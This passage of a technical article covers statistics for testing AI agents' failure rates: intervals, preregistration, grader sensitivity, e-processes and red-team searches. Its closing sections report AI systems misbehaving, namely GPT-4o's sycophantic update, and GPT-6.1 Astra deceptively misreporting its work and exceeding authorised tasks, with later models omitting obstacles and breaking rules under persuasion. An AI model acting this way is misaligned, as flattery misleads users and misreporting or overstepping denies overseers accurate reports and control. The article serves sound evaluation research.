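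A margin of 9 points is still too wide to detect small improvements. Averaged over the agents, the rules reduced serious errors by 2.8 points and the checker reduced them by another 3.5. Detecting a 3.5-point reduction in a single agent with 80% power would take about (2.8 × 0.26/0.035)² = 433 scenarios. Three radiologists reviewed every scenario, so a study of that size may not have been realistic.

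Under the plan, the team allowed up to three attempts after a technical failure, applied the same rule to every arrangement, and logged each retry. It excluded no runs and counted refusals and exhausted budgets as failed tasks. The study reports task success alongside serious errors because an agent that refuses a task writes nothing false and could look safe.

### Why the percentile bootstrap failed

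Before the study, the team used simulations to compare several ways of computing confidence intervals. The percentile bootstrap, which METR uses, gave intervals that were too narrow. The team instead used an interval based on the t-distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from few scenarios.

In one published result, adding the checker to Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the versions without misleading statements removed an error in one scenario and changed nothing in the other 47. The estimated change is −2.1 points, with a t-interval from −6.5 to +2.4. A percentile bootstrap that resamples the 16 scenarios of each task would give about −6.3 to 0. No scenario in the data got worse, so this bootstrap can never give a positive value, and a single improved scenario would seem to rule out any harm from the checker. The team's cross-check, a more elaborate bootstrap, gave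 −2.1 to +0.5 and was probably also too narrow. The cause is much the same as in tests with few clusters, since only one scenario carried any information about the change.

The t-interval also has zero width when every scenario shows the same difference. For GPT-6.1-Sol on the same versions, the checker changed no scenario's result, so the study's table gives a difference of 0.0 with an interval from 0.0 to 0.0. An exact calculation would give an upper bound of 6.1% on the share of similar scenarios whose result the checker would change.

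The plan called for exact Clopper–Pearson bounds only if an arrangement had no failures. In the main results for all 48 scenarios, every arrangement had at least one. Under an alternative definition of severity, Claude Sonnet 5.5 with both safeguards had no serious errors in the 48 versions without misleading statements, which again gives an upper bound of 6.1%.

### Results and wording

With permissions only, the share of runs with a serious error ranged from 7.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 27.1% for GLM-5.3. The table gives averages over the six agents.

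| Arrangement | All versions (95% interval) | Without misleading statement | With misleading statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% (12.7 to 26.2) | 14.9% | 25.0% |
| With rules | 16.7% (11.0 to 22.3) | 11.5% | 21.6% |
| With rules and checker | 13.2% (8.0 to 18.4) | 8.3% | 17.4% |

Together, the two safeguards reduced serious errors by 6.2 points, with an interval of 3.0 to 9.5. For the rules alone, the interval ran from a 6.1-point reduction to a 0.5-point increase. Task success did not fall detectably, although about two thirds of the actions the safeguards blocked would have been harmless.

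The team had also decided in advance to describe an interval that excludes zero as an indication of a change, and otherwise to report the range of compatible effects. None of the intervals for the planned comparisons of single agents over all versions excluded zero. The intervals for the averages over six agents did, but the team labels that analysis exploratory. Its conclusion that the safeguards "reduced" serious errors is therefore stronger than the wording it had agreed to use.

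Fixing the method in advance mattered for GLM-5.3. The t-interval for the effect of adding the checker ran from −15.4 to +0.8 points, which includes zero, while the cross-check interval ran from −16.2 to −0.1, which excludes it. A team that chose its method after seeing the results could have used the second interval to report an improvement.

Eminovic and colleagues state that they fixed the protocol, scenarios, scoring and analysis code before the first main run, but they name no public registry. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) defines preregistration as a public commitment to hypotheses, methods and analysis before data collection. By that definition, the study had a fixed plan but has not been shown to be preregistered, so readers mostly have to trust the team's account of what it decided and when.

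### Runs needed to show a low failure rate

The radiology study was designed to measure differences between arrangements. A test meant to show that a failure rate is low needs a different calculation. Suppose testers want to show that the rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. If they allow at most c failures in n independent runs, a system with a rate of exactly 1% must have no more than a 5% chance of passing:

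Σ C(n, i) · 0.01^i · 0.99^(n−i) ≤ 0.05, summed from i = 0 to c.

With no failures allowed, this reduces to 0.99^n ≤ 0.05, and the smallest n that satisfies it is 299. The table also gives the test's power, which here is the chance that a system with a given true failure rate passes.

| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Power at a true rate of 0.1% | At 0.2% | At 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 55% | 22% |
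| 1 | 473 | 92% | 76% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 87% | 39% |

The 299-run test is the shortest, but it often rejects good systems. A system that fails once in 1,000 runs, a tenth of the 1% limit, has a 26% chance of failing the test. To pass 80% of the time, its failure rate would have to be about 0.075%. A developer who expects a rate near 0.2% should choose a longer test, and a system with a rate of 0.5% will probably fail all three. After a failed test, the true rate could still be above or below 1%.

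### Choosing the tolerated rate

The limit of 1% is only an example. A reasonable limit depends on how often people will use the system and how much harm a failure does:

tolerated rate = tolerated incidents / (uses × share of failures that nobody catches in time).

Suppose a hospital expects an agent to make 50,000 entries a year and its staff to catch 80% of serious errors before they affect a patient. If the hospital tolerates five uncaught serious errors a year, the limit is 5/(50,000 × 0.2) = 0.05%, and the test needs 5,990 independent runs without a failure. A limit of 1% would allow 100 uncaught serious errors a year. The hospital might tolerate 500 uncaught minor errors a year, such as imprecise sources. The limit for these is 5%, and 59 runs without a failure are enough.

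If the hospital can't afford 5,990 runs, it shouldn't raise the failure limit just to fit its budget. It could restrict the agent to 2,500 entries in the first year, so that 299 runs would be enough to test for the same maximum of five errors. It could also have a doctor approve every entry, but it would then need evidence of how many errors doctors catch.

### More runs for clustered results

All of these numbers assume independent runs. If testers repeat each scenario, they have to multiply the number of runs by the design effect described earlier, which depends on the correlation between runs of the same scenario. In the radiology study, the two locally run agents completed every version three times, and Cohen's κ (agreement beyond chance) between repeated runs was 0.59 to 0.66. For repeated runs of one agent, κ is close to the correlation, so these values can serve as a rough estimate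 of it.

With five runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.6 between them, the design effect is 3.4, so the study needs 1,020 runs on 204 scenarios instead of 299 runs on separate scenarios. This saves 95 scenarios but more than triples the number of runs. The correlation may differ when failures are much rarer, so the cautious choice is 299 separate scenarios.

Even separate cases may share a source. *AgentS4D* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that work with files and software, has 328 cases derived from 76 source tasks, and computes its intervals by resampling the tasks. If the cases were independent, an agent with no failures in all 328 would have an upper bound of 0.9% on its failure rate. Counting the source tasks instead gives an upper bound of 3.9% on the chance that a new task leads to at least one failure.

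### What a preregistration has to fix

Testers have to fix the following before the first counted run.

| Decision | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| System version, including prompts, tools and settings | Testing several versions and reporting the best, or releasing a different one |
| Conditions, including tasks and resource limits | Replacing hard tasks after a bad result |
| Definition of failure and levels of severity | Reclassifying an awkward failure as minor |
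| Grader and its measured error rate | Changing the grader until failures disappear |
| Exclusions and retries | Removing failures as technical faults |
| Sample size and number of failures allowed | Presenting a small clean test as sufficient |
| Stopping rule | Stopping while the count is still zero, or continuing until it looks better |
| Strata, the groups of tasks to report separately | Hiding failures in a large total, or searching for a favourable group |
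| Decision that follows from each result | Moving the limit after seeing the count |

Testers have to specify the exact version of the system. OpenAI offered no dated version of GPT-6.1-Sol, so the model behind that name may already have changed since the radiology study. Testers also have to disclose earlier attempts. If a team tries ten prompts that each lead to a 1% failure rate, and tests each one 299 times, it has a 40% chance of getting at least one test with no failures to report. Vaccaro therefore asks researchers to register how many prompts and models they tried in pilot tests. Her simulation of one psychological bias in language models covered 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other choices. The measured bias ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher could have found support for almost any conclusion.

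The stopping rule needs particular care when failures are rare. Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, recommends running a system until the confidence interval is narrow enough or the budget runs out, which is sensible for estimating an ordinary success rate. But with a target width of 10 percentage points, one of the article's examples, the recommended Wilson interval is narrow enough after 35 runs without a failure. An agent that fails 5% of the time has a 17% chance of completing those 35 runs without failing. Valid early stopping requires other methods, which the next section explains.

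A decision rule should allow for an inconclusive result. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026), a company's report on its own product, describes a test of whether a language model could predict which of two web pages would perform better. The team needed about 140 usable predictions but expected only 33, so it ruled out the verdict "confirmed" in advance. The result was poor, and the team reported it as inconclusive. A safety test with too few runs should also rule out "confirmed" in advance.

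John Horton and colleagues see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make it easier to keep trying until something works. Another objection to preregistration is that researchers could run the experiment first and register the plan afterwards. Vaccaro's template requires them to confirm that data collection has not begun, which makes cheating riskier but can't prevent it. An outside tester who keeps the tasks secret until the plan is public would give better protection.

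Recent studies differ in how closely they followed their plans. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) used software that refused to start an experiment unless the protocol matched the committed version exactly. It recorded one of its 15 planned runs as missing after that run failed five times. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) froze each amendment before the runs it governed and disclosed a result that had not been entered in the plan as required. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) registered five runs, excluding a pilot, but changed the plan after three of the results had been seen, so that the pilot counted as the first run. The paper disclosed the change, but readers can't know whether different results would have led to the same decision. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting format, asks evaluators to register thresholds and decision rules publicly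 and to state which deviations they allow.

### Adding runs or discarding a failure

The 5% error probability holds only if the team fixes the number of runs and the failure limit before the test. Suppose a team plans 299 runs with no failures allowed, and one run fails. If the team then continues to 473 runs, where the limit in the table above is one failure, it gives a bad system another chance to pass. The next table shows how often a system with a true failure rate of 1% would pass, depending on how the team responds to a failure.

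| Response to a failure | Chance that the system passes |
|---|---|
| Accept that the system did not pass | 5% |
| Extend to 473 runs after one failure, and to 628 after two | 9% |
| Start again with 299 new runs, up to three tests in all | 14% |
| Discard one failure as a fluke | 20% |

Discarding one failure is the worst of these, because it changes the rule from "no failures in 299 runs" to "at most one". It is also tempting, because almost any rare failure looks like a fluke. A system that fails 1% of the time will usually succeed when the failed run is repeated, so a successful repeat does not show whether the first failure was real.

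The team can still report the upper bound for one failure in 299 runs, which is 1.6%. It can also register a larger test, count only new runs, and publish the first result as well. If developers repair the system, the repaired version needs its own test. If a run stops because of a power cut, the team can repeat it under a retry rule written beforehand, as the radiology researchers did.

### Graders that miss failures

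A zero count can also come from a grader that misses failures. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders in conversation. Its automatic release check flagged none of 100 conversations, which would normally give an upper bound of 3.0% on the failure rate. A human reviewer found 23 distinct defects in the same conversations.

In a set of 220 conversations, the language model that judged them wrote notes about suspected faults in 125. But its form had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalization, so it filed 113 of 114 notes about faulty order confirmations or shopping carts under brand voice. The release check didn't use these scores. It was triggered only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule, so testing more conversations would have produced more results of zero failures.

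A grader has two error rates. Its sensitivity s is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity c is the share of good runs it passes. If the true failure rate is p, the grader will flag a share

q = s·p + (1−c)(1−p)

of all runs. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for the true rate:

p = (q + c − 1)/(s + c − 1).

This correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, doesn't help when q is 0. The estimate is then zero or negative for any grader better than chance, whether it misses 10% of failures or 90%. The correction is also unstable with a weak grader, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) traces to the denominator. If s is 20% and c is 95%, the denominator is 0.15, and an error of one percentage point in q moves the estimate by almost seven percentage points.

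Sensitivity matters most in a test that allows no failures. A run produces a flagged failure with probability at least s·p, where s is the sensitivity and p is the failure rate. For p = 0.01, the number of runs n must therefore satisfy (1 − 0.01·s)^n ≤ 0.05.

| Share of failures the grader catches | Clean runs needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 299 |
| 80% | 373 |
| 50% | 598 |
| 20% | 1,497 |
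| 0% | No number is enough |

Testers also have to measure the grader's sensitivity, and that measurement has its own error. Suppose the grader catches all of 50 known failures. To keep 95% confidence overall, testers can allow each of the two measurements a 2.5% chance of error. The sensitivity is then at least 92.9%, and the test needs 396 clean runs instead of 299.

This works only if the known failures resemble the ones that agents will produce. The radiology team required its scoring program to detect a scripted typical error for every version. But the program ignored free text and didn't count unexpected types of statement about a known finding as violations, and no independent radiologist checked its scoring of the agents' runs. The team found no serious errors when it searched the free text and read 15 randomly chosen runs in full. Those 15 runs alone would be consistent with missed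 errors in up to 18.1% of similar runs.

Human reviewers miss failures too. When two people independently reviewed 80 of the ordering agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and they agreed on 8. Adding more language models as judges may help less than expected, because they can miss the same failures. Dooskin estimates that a panel of 16 votes provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

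False alarms inflate the failure count. A grader that wrongly flags 2% of good runs would flag about six in 299 even if the agent never failed. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the failure limit for this. With that false-alarm rate and a sensitivity of 80%, a 1% limit on true failures becomes a limit of 0.02 + (0.80 − 0.02) × 0.01 ≈ 2.8% on flagged runs. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within their permitted scope, uses a judge that flags too many runs, and reports corrected rates only as a check on its main results. For a test that allows no failures, people can instead review every flagged run against the written definition of failure. The plan has to name these reviewers and their procedure in advance so that the review doesn't become another way to discard failures.

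## Test suites that choose the next case from earlier results

A fixed plan such as the 299-run test sets the cases and the number of runs before testing starts. Agent runs are expensive, though, and early results often suggest what to test next. A test suite is adaptive if earlier results influence which case comes next or when testing stops. Testers adapt for different reasons, with different effects on the statistics:

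- They stop as soon as the results look good enough, which raises the chance of a wrong conclusion unless the method allows for it.
- They choose the cases that will tell them most about the average, which distorts the average unless they correct for the selection.
- They search for failures by changing a case in response to what the agent does, which can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is in ordinary use.

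### Repeated looks at an ordinary interval

An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value if an analyst computes it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. An analyst who recomputes it as results arrive, and stops at the first favourable interval, risks another error at each look. Five looks at separate data would give a 23% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.95⁵). Successive looks at one growing data set share most of their results, so the chance rises more slowly. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the figures for a trial that compares two equally good treatments and tests for a difference at the 5% level after each equal-sized group of patients.

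| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

With no limit on the number of looks, the chance approaches 100%. Reporting only the range that all the intervals share doesn't help, because that range has no coverage guarantee (*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, 2020).

Upper bounds on a failure rate have the same problem. In the previous section, an agent that fails 1% of the time had a 9% chance of passing when the team extended the test after one or two failures. If the team instead recomputes the bound after every run and stops once it has fallen to 1%, the agent has about a 12% chance of passing within 1,000 runs.

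### A running score that permits early stopping

An e-process is a running score of the evidence against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the score has only a limited chance of ever growing large. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, compares the score to the winnings of someone who bets against the hypothesis in a fair game. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) surveys these methods, which stay valid when an analyst checks the results continuously and stops for any reason.

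Suppose testers want to exclude a failure rate of 1% or more, and they hope that the true rate is about 0.1%. The score starts at 1. After each run they multiply it by the probability of that result at a rate of 0.1%, divided by its probability at a rate of 1%:

- after a pass, by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.0091
- after a failure, by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1.

The testers may declare the rate below 1% as soon as the score reaches 20. In betting terms, a gambler puts 90% of her money on a pass every time, at odds that are fair if the agent fails 1% of the time. A pass earns her 0.9% and a failure costs her the 90%. At a failure rate of exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

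0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1,

so on average she neither gains nor loses. At a higher failure rate she loses. If she started with 1 and had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, she could stop at 20 and come out ahead on average, which is impossible in a fair game. A bad agent therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching the threshold, however often the testers look.

With no failures, the score reaches 20 after 332 passes, the smallest n for which (0.999/0.99)^n is at least 20. One failure divides the score by ten, and recovering from it takes about 254 more passes. The next table compares this rule with fixed tests. Its percentages are the chance that an agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes the fixed test, or reaches a score of 20 by that run.

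| Failures | Fixed test that allows this many | Running score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 runs (74%) | 332 runs (72%) |
| 1 | 473 runs (92%) | 587 runs (90%) |
| 2 | 628 runs (97%) | 842 runs (96%) |

A team using the running score doesn't have to choose one row before testing, as it would with a fixed plan, and it can continue after a failure. This takes 33 extra runs if no run fails, and more after each failure. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1% needs about 445 runs on average to reach a score of 20.

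The team can also stop when its budget runs out and resume later. *Safe Testing* (2019) proves that analysts may multiply scores from successive samples even if the first result influenced the decision to collect more. For example, 200 runs without a failure give a score of 6.1 and another 132 give 3.3, for a product of just over 20. This works only if the agent hasn't changed between samples.

### Agents between the two rates

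This rule uses the same multipliers as the sequential test Abraham Wald published in the 1940s. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* reports that manufacturers used Wald's test for quality control during the Second World War, but it never became common in clinical trials. One possible reason is that the test may never end if the truth lies between the two hypotheses.

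That can happen here too. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% satisfies the 1% limit, but its score tends to shrink because one failure cancels the gains from many passes. The score has only about a 51% chance of ever reaching 20. Using 0.5% as the comparison rate would make each failure lower the score less, but would raise the number of clean runs needed from 332 to 595.

Testers who don't know what failure rate to expect can average two scores, one for each comparison rate. The averaged score is also a valid e-process. It reaches 20 after 387 runs with no failures. If the agent's true failure rate is 0.5%, the score will still reach 20 eventually, in under 2,400 runs on average.

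In simulations of agent reliability by Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, certification took between 14.6 and 403.9 runs on average, depending on the size of the bets. The false-certification rate never exceeded 4.71%, so poorly chosen bets required more runs but didn't weaken the guarantee.

A general-purpose method can need many more runs. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an interval for independent samples that is meant to hold at every sample size. Its margin is wide enough for a rate near 50%, where random variation is large, and the interval would need about 32,300 runs without a failure for its upper end to fall to 1%.

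### The condition on each run

The 5% guarantee requires that an agent as bad as hypothesized have at least a 1% chance of failing the next run, whatever happened in earlier runs. The runs don't need to be independent. For example, a failure may leave behind damaged files that make the next run more likely to fail. Such dependence lowers the score and can't cause a false pass.

Bhardwaj and colleagues wanted a method that doesn't assume independence because copies of one model tend to fail together. When one agent handed its work to another that used the same model, both failed on 90.0% of the tasks where at least one failed. Their e-process treats the pair as one system and records only whether the whole task succeeded, so dependence between the two agents doesn't affect its validity.

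Dependence between runs can cause false certification when it makes later failures less likely. Suppose a server setting, fixed for each test series, makes the agent fail every run in 1% of series and pass every run in the other 99%. Any single run has a 1% chance of failing, but if the first run passes, every later run does too, so the score reaches 20 in 99% of series. Bhardwaj and colleagues give a similar example, in which one coin toss decides every outcome and the false-certification rate is 50% instead of 5%.

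Repeated runs of one scenario can break the condition in the same way. An agent that passes a scenario once will probably pass it again, even if it always fails on 1% of scenarios. The simplest way to meet the condition is to use each scenario once and draw it at random, independently of earlier results.

A score of 20 is evidence only against the claim that the failure probability was at least 1% on every run. To conclude that the agent's failure rate is below 1%, testers must assume that the rate stayed the same throughout. If they put the 400 easiest cases first, the score could reach 20 before a hard case came up. Once the score reaches 20, the statistical conclusion stands even if many failures follow, and Bhardwaj and colleagues require their software to follow this rule. The agent's owner should still treat a later series of failures as a sign that something has changed.

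### Choosing informative cases with CELEUS

Testers can sometimes guess which cases the agent will get right, and they learn little from checking those cases. *CELEUS* (2026) describes a method that uses such guesses to estimate a model's average error from fewer checked answers. The method starts with a fixed pool of cases and a predicted error for each one. It picks a case at random, favoring cases where the prediction is more likely to be wrong, and then someone checks the real answer.

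Selection of this kind would bias a simple average, so CELEUS corrects for it. At each step, it forms an estimate of the average error over the whole pool:

(known errors + predicted errors for the remaining cases)/N + (actual error − predicted error)/(N · q).

Here N is the number of cases in the pool, q is the program's probability of picking the new case, and the last term compares that case's actual and predicted errors. Dividing by q works like the importance weights described earlier.

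A pool of four cases shows why this works. The model gets only case C wrong, so its true average error is 0.25, while the average predicted error is 0.30.

| Case | Predicted error | Actual error | Chance of selection | Estimate if selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 10% | 0.05 |
| B | 0.1 | 0 | 10% | 0.05 |
| C | 0.5 | 1 | 40% | 0.6125 |
| D | 0.5 | 0 | 40% | −0.0125 |

The four estimates average exactly 0.25 when weighted by the chance of selection. Better predictions make the estimates vary less, but the average is correct even when the predictions are bad. CELEUS also gives every remaining case at least 40% of the chance it would have in a purely random draw, so no case gets a very large weight.

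The program then runs an e-process against each of 2,000 possible values of the average error. Each e-process splits its starting stake equally between a bet that the true value is higher and a bet that it is lower. The program rules out a value when its e-process reaches 40, and the interval covers the remaining values. The threshold is 40 instead of 20 because CELEUS reserves half of the 5% error probability for the difference between the pool and the wider population of cases. In the main experiments, testing stopped when the interval was 5 percentage points wide.

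The researchers checked coverage in 50 experiments of 1,000 simulated tests each. CELEUS intervals missed the true value 2.1% of the time, within the allowed 5%. Intervals from an earlier method, Cer-Eval, missed it 16.1% of the time. Cer-Eval groups the cases using earlier results and then computes its interval from the same results, and its proof of coverage doesn't account for this reuse.

To measure savings, the researchers used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters as surrogates, which take less compute to run and help predict where a larger model will go wrong. They predicted the larger model's error from its uncertainty about its own answer. The program favoured cases where the larger model was confident but the surrogate disagreed with it. The table shows the median number of checked answers in tests of sentiment (SST-2), general knowledge (MMLU) and news topics (AG News).

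| Test | Cases in pool | Simple e-process | CELEUS | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,156 | 54% |
| MMLU | 115,700 | 8,144 | 3,242 | 60% |
| AG News | 127,600 | 15,336 | 5,840 | 62% |

Most of this saving remains without the surrogate, since a version of CELEUS with no predictions and random selection already needed 37 to 46% fewer answers than the simple e-process. The comparison also leaves out the option of fixing the sample size in advance. An ordinary 95% interval 5 points wide then takes at most about 1,537 randomly chosen cases, fewer than half as many as CELEUS used on any of the three tests. CELEUS is therefore worth considering mainly when testers need to watch the interval and decide as they go whether to stop.

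In another test, the researchers scored the toxicity of free-form replies, and CELEUS needed 29% fewer evaluations than the simple e-process. They had tried five settings for the minimum chance of selection on the same data and kept the best, which they acknowledge may favour their method.

### CELEUS and agent tests

The researchers didn't test any agents, and several features of CELEUS fit agent tests poorly. In the three main tests, the program needed the larger model's answer to every case in the pool before it could choose which ones to check. This reduced the number of labels needed but not the number of model runs, which are often the expensive part of an agent test. In the toxicity test, the program avoided this problem by using only the surrogate's replies to choose cases.

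The theory also assumes that each case has a fixed result that doesn't depend on the order of testing, which is often not true of agents. A claim about new cases also requires the model to be fixed before anyone draws the pool, so developers can't use the same pool to improve an agent and to make the final estimate.

Small pools also widen the interval. Allowing for the difference between the pool and the population adds 0.44 percentage points to each side for MMLU, but 6.6 points for a suite of 500 tasks. With fewer than about 3,500 tasks, the interval stays more than 5 points wide even if testers check every task. An estimate for the pool alone doesn't need this allowance. But even an interval 5 points wide is far too coarse for a release limit of 1%, so the pass-and-failure score above is better for rare failures.

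### Searching for failures

A red team is a group that deliberately tries to make a system fail. Its members may start with an ordinary request, notice that the agent hesitates, and reword the request until the agent does something harmful. Programs can do the same. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes one that generates new cases during the test. The paper's measures include the number of distinct confirmed weaknesses found per unit of time and how often each can be triggered again. These measures suit a search better than an overall failure rate.

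The share of failed attempts in a search is a poor estimate of how often an agent fails in ordinary use. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong files in response to one kind of request, which makes up one in 10,000 of its real tasks. A searcher finds this weakness after 20 attempts and spends the next 80 exploring it. The searcher records 60 failures in the 100 attempts, or 60%, but this weakness can affect at most 0.01% of ordinary tasks. A searcher who found it later might have reported 10% for the same agent. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that researchers should compare attack success rates only if they have defined what each rate estimates and measured it validly.

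Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each based on the last, has carried out one trial. An independent repeat has to start from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. Ten independent searches of 100 attempts each, all without a failure, therefore count as 0 failures in 10 trials, not 0 in 1,000. The upper bound is 25.9% instead of 0.3%, and it applies to the chance that another search of the same kind finds a failure, not to the failure rate in ordinary use, because the searches may never have tried the requests that cause failures there.

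Test cases can be unlike ordinary requests. Kaur, who works at the research arm of a security company, compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared wording, the test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. They can still be good tests of deliberate misuse, since most real users aren't attackers.

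How strongly a search that finds no failures suggests an agent is safe depends on how often the same search would report a failure in safe and unsafe agents. If it reports one in 90% of unsafe agents and 10% of safe ones, finding nothing divides the odds that the agent is unsafe by nine (0.9/0.1). If it instead reports one in 85% of safe agents, finding nothing divides the odds by only 1.5 (0.15/0.1). Kaur recommends measuring the rate for unsafe agents on a model known to have the weakness. Without this check, the search may have found nothing only because the searchers were unskilled.

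One reproducible failure proves that the agent can fail in that way. If the failure is severe, this may be reason enough to delay a release, whatever the failure rate.

### Search first, then confirm on fresh cases

Testers can combine a free search with a valid estimate if they keep the data separate. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) applies this principle to comparisons between models. Pilot runs may determine which comparisons the researchers test, but none of the pilot results count towards the final score. For an agent, the procedure could be:

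1. Search for failures by any method, record every one, and repair the agent.
2. Fix the agent's version and preregister the confirmation test, including the rule for drawing cases and the rule for stopping.
3. Draw fresh cases by that rule, for example at random from a large set of real requests that nobody used in the search or the repairs.
4. Run the confirmation test and count only its results.
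5. If the agent doesn't pass and the developers change it, return to the second step with a new set of cases and a score of 1.

New cases are necessary because developers may repair only the failures they have seen. Suppose an agent fails on 2% of cases, and a confirmation test of 299 cases produces six failures. The developers add an instruction for each of the six, and each instruction fixes only its own case. The agent now has no failures on the same 299 cases, and the usual calculation gives an upper bound of 1.0%, although the failure rate on new cases is still 2%. The agent would have only a 0.2% chance of passing 299 new cases.

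The old cases are still useful as regression tests, which developers repeat after every change to check that a known failure hasn't returned, but they can't provide the bound for the new version. Kaur recommends that independent organisations keep reserve sets of cases under controlled access, which would also prevent developers from training on them.

Repeating the confirmation test after each change to the agent has the same problem as repeated looks, because each new version gets another chance to pass by luck, like the ten prompts in the previous section. A team can limit the total risk of a lucky pass by doubling the threshold after every change.

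| Version tested | Score needed | Clean runs needed | Largest chance of a false pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 408 | 2.5% |
| Second | 80 | 485 | 1.25% |
| Third | 160 | 561 | 0.625% |

These chances add up to less than 5% however many versions follow, and each new version needs only about 77 more clean runs than the last. The bigger problem is finding enough fresh cases, since three versions would use 1,454 even if no run failed.

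A random sample of ordinary requests will rarely include the dangerous ones that a search uncovers. If a weakness affects one request in 10,000, a random sample of 332 has only a 3% chance of including an affected request. After repairing the weakness, the team needs a second confirmation test with fresh examples of that kind of request, also drawn by a rule fixed in advance. For the file-deleting agent, the rule could combine randomly chosen folders, file names and wordings that the developers haven't seen. This test would give a failure rate for deletion requests, which the team should report separately from the rate for ordinary use.

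## Release decisions when the average improves but a critical group of tasks gets worse

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update had passed the company's checks.

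The automated tests, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally gave good results. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing ratings, preferences and usage. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched the update.

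None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block a release.

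A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the fault can raise a model's ratings, and more users would only have narrowed the interval around a misleading result. The update had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together.

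After the withdrawal, OpenAI said that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could now block a launch even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of a problem was an indirect measure or testers' impressions. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned an optional trial phase for some updates. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a fault that affects one user in 1,000 would reach half a million people.

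### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because of the model's behaviour. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. In some tests it inaccurately reported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user.

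The model had improved in other ways. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it was less prone to "model laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult. An agent that persists will complete more tasks, but it may also persist when it should stop and ask. An overall score that combined the two could have risen. OpenAI had reported them separately for the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, whose system card has separate sections on obeying restrictions and deceiving users.

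Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the base model and train it further. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after the cancellation. The new model still had problems reporting its work. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) says that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol more often fail to mention obstacles they met. In early tests, they were also easier than GPT-6 Astra to persuade to break their rules. OpenAI adjusted the models' refusals and said it was investigating the omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception".

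OpenAI therefore held back GPT-6.1 partly because it misreported its work, but released GPT-6.2 even though its reporting had also become worse. Both decisions may have been right, since the second decline may have been smaller or less harmful. But the press accounts give no failure rates and no limit that OpenAI had set beforehand, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 had missed or whether OpenAI had changed the standard.

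### A higher average with more destroyed data

Suppose a company tests two versions of an agent on the same 1,000 tasks. An agent that fails one of the 950 routine tasks leaves the work undone, but one that fails any of the other 50 destroys data.

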